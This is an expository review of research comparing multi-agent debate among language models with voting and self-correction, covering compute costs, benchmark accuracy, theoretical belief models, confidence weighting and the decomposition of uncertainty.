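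Counting tokens overstates the computing time debate takes, because a model reads faster than it writes. It can process all the tokens of a prompt together, but it produces its response one token at a time, and the hardware must load the model's weights from memory again for each new token. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for estimating computing time. Each token read or written takes about two arithmetic operations per model parameter. The time for reading or writing is the longer of two times, one for the arithmetic and one for moving the weights.

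On the assumed hardware, with 16 requests handled together, writing a token takes about 12 times as long as reading one. At that ratio, the Qwen debates on GSM-Hard take about 1.4 times as much processing time as self-correction, although they use 3.4 times as many tokens. Processing time is the relevant measure for someone who runs the model on their own machines, while a customer's cost depends on what the provider charges for tokens read and tokens written.

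Even at the same cost, a debate keeps the user waiting longer than a vote. Voting agents can all work at once, so the wait is about as long as the slowest response. A debate with *T* rounds of exchange has *T* + 1 stages, and no agent can begin a stage until every agent it reads from has finished the previous one. If a response takes ten seconds, a vote takes about ten seconds and a debate with two rounds takes at least thirty. Adding agents hardly lengthens the wait if there is enough hardware, but adding rounds does. Self-correction also takes longer than a vote because each attempt follows the last.

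### Comparisons at equal budgets

Wunderlich and colleagues compared procedures by estimated computing time and reached a conclusion more favorable to debate. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and allowed each procedure up to about 20 times the computing time of a single answer. They also tested mixture-of-agents, in which several copies of the model answer, other copies read those answers and write new ones, and one more copy writes the final answer. Each copy sees only the answers from the previous step, so the prompts don't keep growing as they do in debate.

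In tests by Wunderlich and colleagues, a single answer was right 64.3% of the time. The best results were 68.7% for voting, with ten responses; 70.0% for debate, with four agents and two rounds; and 71.4% for mixture-of-agents. Debate's lead over voting is 1.3 points, and each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, yet Wunderlich and colleagues say that multi-agent methods consistently outperform single-agent ones. They also chose the best of several debate set-ups on the same questions they used for the comparison, which favors methods with more settings to vary. Huang and colleagues had already found in 2024 that debate had no advantage over voting on GSM8K when both used the same number of responses.

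More rounds did not reliably improve accuracy, and it fell with more than four agents. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend voting for budgets up to about three times the cost of a single answer. They also found that a larger model can be a better use of money than any of these procedures. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, every procedure stayed below 53% accuracy, even when it took more computing time than a single answer from the 70-billion-parameter version.

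Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, equalized the budget in another way, by capping the total number of thinking tokens, which a model uses for intermediate reasoning. Prompts and final answers didn't count toward the cap. A single agent could use all the tokens, while the agents in a group had to share them. In the debate version, two agents answered and criticized each other's answers, and an aggregator then gave the final answer. The questions were multi-hop, meaning each required several facts in sequence, such as a person's birthplace and then the river that runs through it.

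The table shows accuracy averaged over two sets of questions and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 |

Debate was the most consistently strong of the five multi-agent designs tested, but on average it beat the single agent only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. This is a poor result for debate, because the budget favored it by not counting the text the agents read. The single agent also used far fewer thinking tokens than the cap allowed, so debate used more reasoning to reach its answers.

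Tran and Kiela offer a theoretical explanation. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in the single agent's context, and *M* the messages that agents pass on. If the agents produce *M* from *C* alone, a theorem called the data processing inequality gives

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about the other. The messages can't contain more information about the answer than the context from which the agents made them. A perfect reasoner would therefore do at least as well with the context as with the messages.

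Real models, however, can make mistakes even when they have all the information they need, and another agent may point out a mistake without adding any information in this technical sense. Tran and Kiela accept that a group may do better when a single agent uses its context badly. They replaced random parts of the input with unrelated words, and at 70% replacement, a team working in sequence overtook the single agent. That team divided the question into steps and didn't debate.

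### Larger models and reasoning models

The benchmark averages from Choi and colleagues and the six main comparisons by Bertalanič and Fortuna all come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Both studies also ran smaller tests with Qwen2.5-32B, and the larger model did not benefit more from debate in either. In Choi and colleagues' test, voting and debate scored nearly the same on GSM8K, at 94.3% and 94.0%. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's test, self-correction beat debate on GSM-Hard by 63.0% to 58.6%, a wider lead than with the 7B model.

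Reasoning models already write out a long chain of thought before they answer, so they may have less need for debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested one, Qwen3-8B, on 100 questions each from GSM-Hard and MMLU. On GSM-Hard, a vote among ten initial answers scored 73.0%, compared with 72.0% after debate and 73.6% after self-correction. On MMLU, debate scored highest, at 90.0%, compared with 86.0% for the initial vote and 87.0% for self-correction, a difference of three or four questions. A single answer scored 85.0% and used 1,473 tokens, while the debate used 21,472.

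Debate looked useful in some cases, including with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in any of these comparisons. With a cap of 5,000 thinking tokens, it answered 47.0% of the harder multi-hop questions correctly by debate and 41.9% alone. But telling the single agent to consider different interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%, which achieved most of the apparent benefit without a second agent. Tran and Kiela warn that the Gemini interface doesn't control or report thinking tokens precisely.

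None of these experiments used the frontier models of late 2026, and easy benchmarks would show little about those models. Wunderlich and colleagues found that using 15 to 20 times as much computing time improved accuracy, averaged over all their procedures, by only 2.2 points on questions that Llama 70B usually got right, but by 9.0 points, from 8.4% to 17.4%, on questions it usually got wrong.

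### Debating only some questions

Debate can fix some answers and spoil others without this showing in the average results. If software could predict which questions would benefit, it could skip debate on the rest. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, examined whether this was possible with two 8-billion-parameter models. For each question, they tried a single answer, a vote among three answers, and a debate between two agents with a moderator. They limited each procedure to 960 output tokens.

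On 300 multi-hop questions, Llama scored 40.3% by voting and 43.7% by debate, while Ministral scored 49.0% by voting and 47.0% by debate. Choosing the better procedure for each question would have raised Llama's score to 56.0% and Ministral's to 58.0%.

On 150 GSM8K problems, debate reduced Llama's score from 83.3% to 60.7%. This may be partly because the shared token limit left each debater only 192 tokens for its initial answer, compared with 320 for each voter.

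Hu and colleagues then examined whether disagreement among the three votes was a sign that a debate would help. The table counts the multi-hop questions on which debate corrected a wrong vote or replaced a correct one with a wrong answer.

| Model and initial votes | Questions | Corrected by debate | Spoiled by debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all three agree | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Llama, two agree | 99 | 14 | 17 |
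| Llama, all differ | 74 | 16 | 2 |
| Ministral, all three agree | 98 | 5 | 8 |
| Ministral, two agree | 109 | 8 | 16 |
| Ministral, all differ | 93 | 14 | 9 |

In the cases Hu and colleagues call "debate-safe", where all three votes differed, debate corrected more answers than it made wrong. With Llama, this was mainly because the vote was right on only 16% of those questions, so there were few correct answers to lose. But debate also corrected 31 of Llama's majority answers, 17 of which were unanimous (the paper's abstract describes all 31 as unanimous). Measuring disagreement can't identify these questions, because the votes looked the same on questions where debate did harm.

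Debating only when all three votes differed scored 45.0% with Llama and 50.7% with Ministral, which is 1.3 and 1.7 points higher than using the best single procedure on every question. Neither gain is statistically significant. At the prices Hu and colleagues quote for Llama, 10,000 questions cost about $4 with single answers, $13 with voting and $32 with debate. They estimate $16 for the selective method, but voting on every question and debating a quarter of them should cost about $21.

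After each unanimous vote, they also asked Llama to give one reason why its answer might be wrong and then decide whether to keep it. It changed its answer in all 127 cases, although 66 of the original answers were correct. The wording of the prompt may have caused this, but either way, the replies did not help identify which questions needed a debate.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from a single answer instead of a vote. It checks the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its final answer, and stops if they indicate confidence. Otherwise a second agent criticizes the solution and the first agent, called the leader, revises it. If confidence is still low, another agent offers hints, and then an "expert" agent may do the same. Only the leader gives answers, so there is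 no vote and no exchange among all agents. With *n* agents, ordinary debate adds *n*(*n* − 1) peer messages to prompts each round, while in this system the number doesn't depend on *n*.

On 500 competition problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 80.0% alone (using about 700 tokens on average), 86.4% with a vote among seven answers (5,200), 74.8% after an ordinary three-agent debate (11,800) and 87.2% with the selective system (1,100). The selective system, voting and ordinary debate ranked in the same order with Llama-3-8B, at 32.9%, 31.8% and 24.1%, but the weaker model's answers were uncertain more often and required more help.

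With GPT-4.1-mini, the four procedures scored within about a point of each other on these problems. On 1,324 problems from the hardest level of the same collection, ordinary debate scored 86.4% and voting 84.7%, but debate used two and a half times as many tokens. The selective system reached 86.6% with far fewer tokens than ordinary debate. Oddly, GPT-4.1-mini scored higher on this hardest level than on the mixed set. The scoring may have rejected correct answers in the mixed set, because the prompt required a plain number and many competition problems don't have one as their answer.

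The savings are large, and the system was at least as accurate as voting in these tests. It is less clear whether the other agents' criticism explains this accuracy, because the leader also gets more attempts at the questions it is unsure about. Bertalanič and Fortuna's results suggest that extra attempts alone can help. A fair control would let the leader revise its answers to the same questions without the other agents.

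Like a unanimous answer, a confident answer can be wrong. Across 2,000 answers from the two commercial models, those in which every answer token had a probability of at least 99% were right 85.5% of the time. About one in seven was wrong, and the system accepted these errors without debate. Yoa and colleagues tolerate them for the sake of efficiency. They report that forcing a debate on such questions often achieves little, because a confident leader tends to keep its answer despite criticism and the other agents, being copies of the same model, tend to make the same mistake.

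## When does exchange move answers toward the truth?

Debate can improve on a vote or a second attempt only if reading other agents' answers makes an agent more likely to be right. Choi and colleagues, whose benchmark results favored voting, also analyzed a mathematical model of debate in which reading those answers does not change an agent's chance of being right, on average. Real agents are more complex, but the model helps show which assumption has to fail before debate can work.

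### Agents that only count answers

In the model, a question has a fixed list of possible answers, and each agent gives every answer a positive weight. An agent's belief in an answer is that answer's share of the agent's total weight. If an agent gives weight 3 to the right answer and weight 2 to the only wrong answer, its belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 60%.

To answer, the agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probabilities that add up to one. The agent's weights determine the average of these draws. It then picks an answer according to the probabilities it drew. The first draw represents the agent's uncertainty about the question, and the second represents the randomness of sampling. In this model, an individual agent's accuracy, averaged over both draws, equals its belief in the right answer. Weights of 30 and 20 also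 give a belief of 60%, but new evidence changes that belief less than it would with smaller weights in the same ratio.

In each exchange, every agent reads all the answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that gave it. This is how a Bayesian would estimate the mix of colored balls in an urn from a sample. But the agents' answers are evidence only of what the agents tend to say, which may be wrong.

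Suppose *N* identical agents each have total weight *S* and belief *p* in the right answer. On average, *Np* of their answers are right, so an agent's expected belief after reading them is

(*pS* + *Np*) / (*S* + *N*) = *p*.

An agent's belief is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. The belief can rise or fall in any one debate, but over many debates the changes average out to zero, however many rounds the agents have.

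If five agents answer independently, each with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, each has a 60% chance of being right, and an immediate majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. If the agents read one another's answers before voting, the vote's accuracy depends on how many of the initial answers were right.

| Right initial answers | How often this happens (%) | Each agent's new accuracy (%) | Accuracy of a vote after the exchange (%) |
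|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 30 | 16.3 |
| 1 | 7.7 | 40 | 31.7 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 50 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 34.6 | 60 | 68.3 |
| 4 | 25.9 | 70 | 83.7 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 80 | 94.2 |

Averaged over all six cases, individual accuracy is still 60%, but the vote is now right only 66.7% of the time. Before the exchange, the agents' errors were independent, and a vote can cancel independent errors. Afterwards, all five agents have read the same answers, so a misleading set makes them all more likely to be wrong at the same time.

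The theorem concerns individual accuracy, so it doesn't rule out debate beating a vote. If the weights are reversed, so that each agent is right 40% of the time, an immediate vote is right in 31.7% of cases and a vote after one exchange is right in 33.3%. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a proof that debate cannot surpass voting in expectation, which overstates the theorem.

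### What the model leaves out

Most importantly, the agents in the model count answers without weighing the reasons behind them, so a full derivation counts as much as a guess. In the cube puzzle that Du and colleagues gave their agents, one of the three found the right answer and the other two then adopted it. Agents that just count answers could have made that switch only by luck.

The model also doesn't account for new work on the problem. The proof covers agents that revise alone, so it predicts that a second attempt won't help them. But in Bertalanič and Fortuna's GSM-Hard test, Qwen agents revising alone ended up solving many problems that none of them had solved at the start, which is hard to reconcile with constant accuracy.

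The proof also requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read each other meet this condition, but agents that read only their neighbors may not. Suppose four agents with weights 1 to 1 form a ring, each reading itself and its two neighbors, and only the first agent answers correctly. The first agent and its neighbors each see one right answer out of three, which puts their belief at 40%. The agent opposite the first sees no right answers, and its belief drops to 20%. In the next exchange, the opposite agent's expected belief rises to 25% because its neighbors are more likely to be right than it is. Its neighbors' expected belief falls to 37.5% because they also read the opposite agent. The four agents' average belief stays at 35%.

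Changing who reads whom can therefore help one agent without helping the group. Yoa and colleagues present their selective system, in which only a leader answers and the other agents advise, as a way to break the symmetry and direct debate toward correct answers. Asymmetry can do that only if the advice favors right answers over wrong ones. Yoa and colleagues contrast the martingale result with a 2025 proof by another team that debate converges on the truth if it starts with a correct answer. Agents that count answers have no such guarantee, because they treat one right answer among five as a single vote.

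### Accuracy from round to round

Choi and colleagues tested the prediction by measuring individual accuracy in each round of debate. They describe the results as essentially flat. The table shows their figures for Qwen2.5-7B and the model's accuracy when it answers alone.

| Benchmark | Answering alone (%) | Round 1 (%) | Round 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 54.0 | 49.4 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 77.4 | 72.9 |
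| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 49.4 | 40.5 |
| HellaSwag | 78.8 | 79.0 | 78.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 82.3 | 83.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7 | 46.1 | 45.6 |

The description fits the medical and everyday-reasoning questions but not formal logic, where accuracy fell by nine points. The figures also leave out the initial answers, because the paper's round 1 comes after the first exchange. If the accuracy of a model answering alone is a fair guide to those initial answers, accuracy fell during the first exchange by 27 points on arithmetic and 10 on GSM8K. The same comparison gives drops of 10 and 8 points for Llama-3.1-8B, though it recovered most of the arithmetic loss in the next round. In mathematics, these agents did worse than counting would predict. The 512-token limit on responses may have contributed, because an agent had to address five solutions within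 it.

A more direct test ran the next round of a formal logic debate five times from the same state. In six such comparisons, average accuracy changed little, by between −0.5 and +2.3 percentage points. With three GPT-4 agents, the accuracy of voting and debate differed by no more than about 1.5 points on four benchmarks, although arithmetic was too easy to reveal much.

Debate can also appear to correct answers when it only makes them easier for software to read. When Choi and colleagues extracted final answers from GSM8K responses with the rules Du and colleagues had used, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When they told every agent to state its answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%.

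### Holding on to correct answers

Nothing in the counting model favors right answers, so Choi and colleagues tried changing debate to favor them. In one version, the software checks each agent's answer against the answer key. Once an agent is right, the software repeats its answer in every later round, while wrong answers can still change. After five rounds in which every agent read all the others' responses, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 82.9% on the seven benchmarks with this version, compared with 70.8% for plain debate and 76.9% for an immediate vote.

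This method works only on questions whose answers are already known. It also overstates what debate could achieve, because each round gives an agent another chance to reach the right answer, even by guessing, and the software keeps every correct answer. Even so, it scored 94% on arithmetic, while voting scored 99%.

The realistic versions use the majority answer as a stand-in for the right one. In the first, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. In the second, each agent has a 30% chance of adopting the majority answer and otherwise responds as usual. After two rounds, both averaged 76.3%, compared with 73.3% for plain debate. After five rounds, they averaged 75.2% and 75.8%. Both times they scored higher than plain debate but slightly lower than the immediate vote, which needs no exchange. This is unsurprising, since the only new information the agents receive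 is the result of a vote.

### Starting from more varied answers

Agents can adopt a right answer from a peer only if some agent has given it. Zhu and colleagues therefore draw ten initial answers instead of five, and start the debate with five that include as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of debates that began with at least one right answer from 79.2% to 91.0% with Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74.2% to 90.3% with Llama-3.1-8B.

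The Qwen figure is puzzling. The average number of different answers per debate rose only from 1.45 to 1.61, so about three quarters of the added answers would have to be right, even though the selection doesn't use the answer key.

Selecting for variety can also lower the share of right answers. Suppose seven of the ten answers are right and the other three are wrong in different ways. The five selected would include all three wrong answers and only two right ones, so the share of right answers would fall from 70% to 40%. Agents that count answers would do worse starting from these five. Zhu and colleagues prove that variety helps, but they assume that debates with more distinct answers succeed at least as often as debates with fewer, which is the point in question.

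They found a statistically significant but weak link between the variety of initial answers and debate's gain. Across 26,624 debates, the correlation was 0.070 for Qwen and 0.019 for Llama, so variety accounts for less than 1% of the variation in gain. They also found that debate tends to help more on harder datasets, where initial answers vary more anyway.

Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, from 1.0 to 1.2 did not increase the number of different answers Qwen gave. Qwen often repeated the same answer in a different style or language, such as Chinese or Korean.

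### Weighing answers by confidence

Telling agents to aim for the truth doesn't seem to be enough. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) told agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer. This did not significantly reduce flips from correct to wrong answers, and in many cases the flips increased.

Confidence could help if agents are more confident when they are right. Suppose that in the earlier example, with weights 3 to 2, each right answer has confidence 0.8 and each wrong one 0.4, and agents add these numbers to their weights instead of 1. One exchange then raises expected individual accuracy from 60% to 65.5%. If the two confidence levels are swapped, accuracy falls to 54.3%. If confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, accuracy stays at 60%.

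Zhu and colleagues prove a general version of the favorable case, in which expected belief in the right answer drifts upward. The proof applies only if agents tend to be more confident when they are right. Before being trained to report confidence, models met this condition only weakly. On a set of hard questions, a right answer from Llama had a 64% chance of having higher confidence than a wrong one, and a right answer from Qwen had a 58% chance, where guessing would give 50%. After training to report confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, both reached about 76%. Further training taught the agents to use one another's confidence scores.

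The table shows accuracy averaged over six benchmarks, with five agents and five rounds.

| Procedure | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Majority vote | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Debate from varied answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Varied answers, training without confidence | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| Confidence training | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Varied answers and confidence training | 76.0 | 70.8 |

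Starting from varied answers improved debate considerably, but debate still scored only about a point higher than voting, even though many more debates now had a right answer available. On MMLU as a whole, debate from varied answers scored lower than voting with both models. Voting also uses only five answers, while starting from varied answers requires generating ten before the debate begins. Confidence training did better. It scored 2.0 points higher with Qwen and 0.9 points higher with Llama than training that left confidence out, which suggests that the confidence scores themselves helped.

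Software can measure how sure an agent is from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, instead of asking the agent. Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang (2024) did this in *DebUnc*, using three-round debates between three copies of a model. Their simplest measure is the entropy at each token, averaged over the agent's response. Entropy is −Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*), summed over all possible next tokens *x*, where *p*(*x*) is the probability the model assigns to *x*. It is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

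They passed this measurement on in two ways. The first method converted it to a confidence score from 1 to 10 and put the score in the other agents' prompts. The second changed attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. It increased attention to responses from confident agents and reduced it for the rest, while keeping the total across all responses the same.

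The gains were small. Averaged over the benchmarks, Mistral-7B scored 53% with plain debate, 54% with entropy-based scores in the prompt and 55% with adjusted attention. Llama-3-8B scored 63%, 63% and 64%. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, run five times, and the baseline was plain debate, not voting. The gains were small partly because entropy was a poor guide to correctness. A right answer had lower entropy than a wrong one only about 63% of the time.

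To test how much a perfect measure of uncertainty could help, Yoffe and colleagues used the answer key to set each agent's confidence. With Mistral, accuracy rose to 67% when they used this confidence to adjust attention, but only to 57% when they put it in the prompt as a score of 10 for right answers and 1 for wrong ones. Agents could have adopted the right answer whenever one was available by choosing an answer with a score of 10. Better measurement is therefore of limited use when agents don't use the scores well.

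Confidence scores also have to be comparable between models. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, ran debates between GPT-4o mini and Phi, a small Microsoft model. The raw scores often didn't show which model was more likely to answer a question correctly. On MMLU, the pair answered 80.1% of questions correctly with raw scores and 83.5% after calibration, which adjusted the scores to match how often each model was right.

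### Where a gain over voting comes from

An average gain doesn't show whether agents recognized a right answer that the vote had missed or found one that nobody had given before. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, separate these cases. Let *V* be the share of questions on which a vote on the initial answers is right. Let *H* be the share on which the vote is wrong but at least one agent is right, and *M* the share on which no agent is right. The gain of debate over the vote is then

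gain = *H* × *R* + *M* × *I* − *V* × *L*.

Debate recovers a correct minority answer on a fraction *R* of the *H* questions, produces a new correct answer on a fraction *I* of the *M* questions, and replaces a correct vote with a wrong answer on a fraction *L* of the *V* questions.

In one of their experiments, four agents based on Qwen3-4B answered 300 questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. The initial vote was right on 217 questions. On another 35, the vote was wrong but at least one agent was right, and debate corrected 16 of these. No agent was right on the remaining 48, and debate corrected 2 of these. Debate also changed 6 correct votes to wrong answers. The net gain of 12 questions raised accuracy from 72.3% to 76.3%.

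The identity holds for any procedure that starts from the same answers, so it doesn't explain why agents change them. It does make different results easier to compare. In the MMLU-Redux example, almost all the gain came from answers that some agent already had. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's GSM-Hard test, by contrast, Qwen's accuracy after debate was 19 points above the share of problems that at least one agent had initially answered correctly, so at least 19 points must have come from correct answers that no agent had at the start.

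When most of the gain comes from recovering correct minority answers, a system that can tell when to overrule the majority might not need debate. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) trains a classifier to make that decision.

Zhao and colleagues also followed the agents round by round on five benchmarks, mostly of mathematics and science. One group used ordinary debate between copies of Qwen3-4B. The other three were teams of copies with small random changes to their weights, and the researchers chose two of these teams so that their members would get different questions right. The table shows the average over all four groups.

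| Stage | Vote correct (%) | At least one agent correct (%) | All agents agree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial answers | 76.1 | 84.0 | 66.5 |
| After two rounds | 78.3 | 82.2 | 86.1 |
| After three rounds | 78.4 | 80.6 | 91.7 |
| After five rounds | 78.2 | 79.3 | 95.8 |

The vote gained about two points in two rounds and then stopped improving. Right answers disappeared altogether from some debates, which left later rounds with fewer right answers to recover. Having a judge model break ties in the initial vote added only 0.4 points, so tie-breaking doesn't account for the gain.

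The agents also converged far more than they would have by only counting answers. In the example with weights 3 to 2, two agents give different answers 48% of the time at first. With counting alone, they would still disagree about 42% of the time after any number of exchanges.

### Results at a similar budget

The four initial answers in that table took much less computation than the debates that followed, so Zhao and colleagues also compared debate with a vote among 20 answers. Four agents that debate for three rounds after their initial answers write 16 responses, although this count leaves out the computation used to read them. The table averages two mathematics benchmarks, one science benchmark and five subjects from MMLU-Redux.

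| Procedure | Qwen3-4B (%) | OLMo-3-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among 20 answers | 71.6 | 58.2 |
| Ordinary debate | 74.8 | 60.1 |
| Debate between complementary agents, chosen without an answer key | 76.2 | 61.5 |
| Debate between complementary agents, chosen with an answer key | 77.0 | 62.6 |

Most of ordinary debate's lead over voting with Qwen comes from a single subject, 60 questions on moral judgments, where voting scored 30% and debate 50%. Without that subject, the lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. In five later reruns, ordinary debate averaged 67.7% on the same 60 questions, so a single run on them is a poor basis for comparison. The reruns did not include voting, but they confirmed an advantage of 1.0 to 2.0 points for the complementary teams over ordinary debate.

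Neither debate nor voting was consistently better on the two mathematics benchmarks, AMC12 (American high-school competition problems) and MATH500 (500 problems from MATH). With Qwen, debate scored 1.5 points higher than voting on AMC12 but 0.7 points lower on MATH500. With OLMo, voting scored higher on both, by 0.7 points on AMC12 and 3.0 points on MATH500.

### Changing only what one agent reads

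Zhao and colleagues extend the counting model by letting an agent give extra weight to an answer after checking the evidence for it. Belief in the right answer rises if that answer's share of the extra weight is larger than the agent's current belief in it. Suppose an agent with weights of 3 to 2 in favor of the right answer reads one right answer and four wrong ones from its peers. Its weights are now 4 to 6, so it will prefer the right answer only if checking gives that answer over 2 more units of extra weight than the wrong one, where 2 units is what two more peers would add. Confidence scores can supply this extra weight, and *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains models to supply it by privately critiquing the debate.

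Nobody can observe this weight inside a language model, so Zhao and colleagues looked for its effects. For each of two models and two benchmarks, GPQA and MMLU-Redux, they took 50 saved debates whose initial answers included both a right and a wrong one. They changed only the messages an agent read from its peers, keeping the question, the agent, its first answer and the list of possible answers fixed. They then measured the log odds that the agent would prefer the right answer.

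A real message from a peer that had answered correctly moved agents strongly toward the right answer. The smallest average shift, for OLMo on GPQA, was 4.57 in log-odds, which is roughly a hundredfold increase in the odds of the right answer. One such message had about the same effect as two short endorsements of the right answer on GPQA, and a larger effect than three on MMLU-Redux. If agents had only counted answers, a full solution would have had no more effect than a single endorsement.

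In the next test, Zhao and colleagues removed every stated answer and every reference to an option from the messages, leaving only the reasoning. They paired correct reasoning with wrong reasoning of the same length. With both models and on both benchmarks, agents favored the right answer more after reading the correct reasoning than after reading the wrong reasoning, by 2.0 to 5.5 on the logarithmic scale. Since there were no answers to count, the agents must have responded to the content.

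That alone doesn't show that they could tell good reasoning from bad, because an agent that believed everything it read would also end up closer to the right answer after correct reasoning than after wrong reasoning. A better test is whether correct reasoning helps more than wrong reasoning harms, compared with a neutral message. It did in all four combinations, by 1.4 to 6.8 on the same scale. But this could also be because the agents were right only about a third of the time with neutral messages, which left wrong reasoning little room to make their answers worse.

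Finally, the agents wrote new answers after reading three short messages that supported the right one. Average accuracy rose from 32.5% with neutral messages to 65.5%. The effect varied greatly between models. Qwen rose from 32% to 46% on GPQA and from 38% to 42% on MMLU-Redux, while OLMo rose from 30% to 86% on GPQA and from 30% to 88% on MMLU-Redux. No matching test had agents write answers after three messages supporting a wrong one, so OLMo may simply be easier to persuade.

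The wording of the debate prompt made little difference to overall accuracy, which was 78.2% when the prompt told agents to verify their answers against their peers' and 78.1% when it made an ordinary request to compare and revise.

In real debates, agents read right and wrong answers together, and OLMo did not always choose the right ones. On 3.3% to 6.3% of the MATH500 problems, depending on the team, the initial vote was wrong although some agent had given the right answer. Yet all four teams finished below their initial vote, by 0.3 to 1.7 points, or only one to five problems out of 300. In every team, debate turned more correct votes wrong than wrong votes correct, even counting right answers that no agent had given at first.

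## How can uncertainty be split into disagreement and instability?

In the debates that Zhao and colleagues followed round by round, the agents came to agree on almost every question, but the vote became only slightly more accurate. Rising agreement is therefore weak evidence that a debate is working. Agreement also doesn't measure how stable each agent's answer is. An agent that answers 595 might answer 560 on a second run with the same prompt.

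Qiao and colleagues calculate a team's total uncertainty about the answer and split it into disagreement, which comes from differences between agents, and instability, which comes from each agent giving varying answers when sampled repeatedly. They call these epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, though those terms usually mean something slightly different.

### Entropy of answers

Entropy, which Yoffe and colleagues calculated over possible next tokens, can also measure how spread out an agent's final answers are. If the agent gives answer *y* with probability *p*(*y*), its answer entropy is

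*H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log *p*(*y*),

summed over all the answers it might give. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and with natural logarithms it is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Two equally likely answers give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. An agent that gives one answer 75% of the time and another 25% of the time has an entropy of 0.81 bits.

Many different chains of reasoning lead to the same answer, so the software can't read these probabilities directly from the model. Qiao and colleagues estimate them by collecting several responses from each agent, extracting the final answers, merging equivalent ones and counting how often each occurs. Without merging, the software would count 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers and report uncertainty where there was none.

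Token entropy, averaged over all the tokens in a response, can be quite different from answer entropy because it also depends on wording. One solution to the gem problem might begin with the rubies and another with an equation. If every solution still ends at 595, answer entropy is zero but token entropy is not. Token entropy can also be much lower than answer entropy. In a 300-token solution where one digit of the answer is equally likely to be either of two values and every other token is certain, token entropy averages 0.003 bits, while answer entropy is 1 bit.

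Qiao and colleagues found that token entropy rose along with accuracy in debates between two small Qwen models. They looked at final answers instead because token entropy can't distinguish disagreement between the agents from variation within each agent.

### The identity

Let *p*ᵢ be the answer distribution of agent *i*, and let *p̄* be the average of all *N* agents' distributions. Then

*H*(*p̄*) = JSD(*p*₁, …, *p*_N) + (1/*N*) Σᵢ *H*(*p*ᵢ).

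The left side is total uncertainty, the first term on the right is disagreement, and the second is instability. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is defined as the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies, so the identity holds for any set of agents, however they reason.

An equivalent formula shows more directly what disagreement measures:

JSD = (1/*N*) Σᵢ Σ_y *p*ᵢ(*y*) log [*p*ᵢ(*y*) / *p̄*(*y*)].

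Disagreement measures how much each agent's distribution differs from the team average. It is zero only if all the agents have the same distribution, and it can't exceed log *N* for *N* agents, which is 1 bit for two agents. It equals the mutual information between an answer and the agent that gave it, which is how much an answer from a randomly chosen agent reveals about which agent that was.

Researchers already used this split for ensembles, groups of separately trained models that make predictions about the same input. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) describes the disagreement term as the most common measure of disagreement in ensembles. Qiao and colleagues treat the debating agents as such an ensemble.

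Two copies of a model can give different answers without disagreeing in this technical sense. In the gem debate, the two copies of GPT-3.5 first answered 595 and 225. They had received the same prompt, so the two had the same chance of giving any particular answer, and the difference counts as instability. It would count as disagreement if one copy reliably answered 595 and the other reliably answered 225.

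### What the labels mean in mathematics

Aleatoric uncertainty usually refers to randomness in what a model is trying to predict. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a fair coin toss, which no amount of training data would help a model predict. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data or a better model could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's widely used introduction, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), helped establish this distinction.

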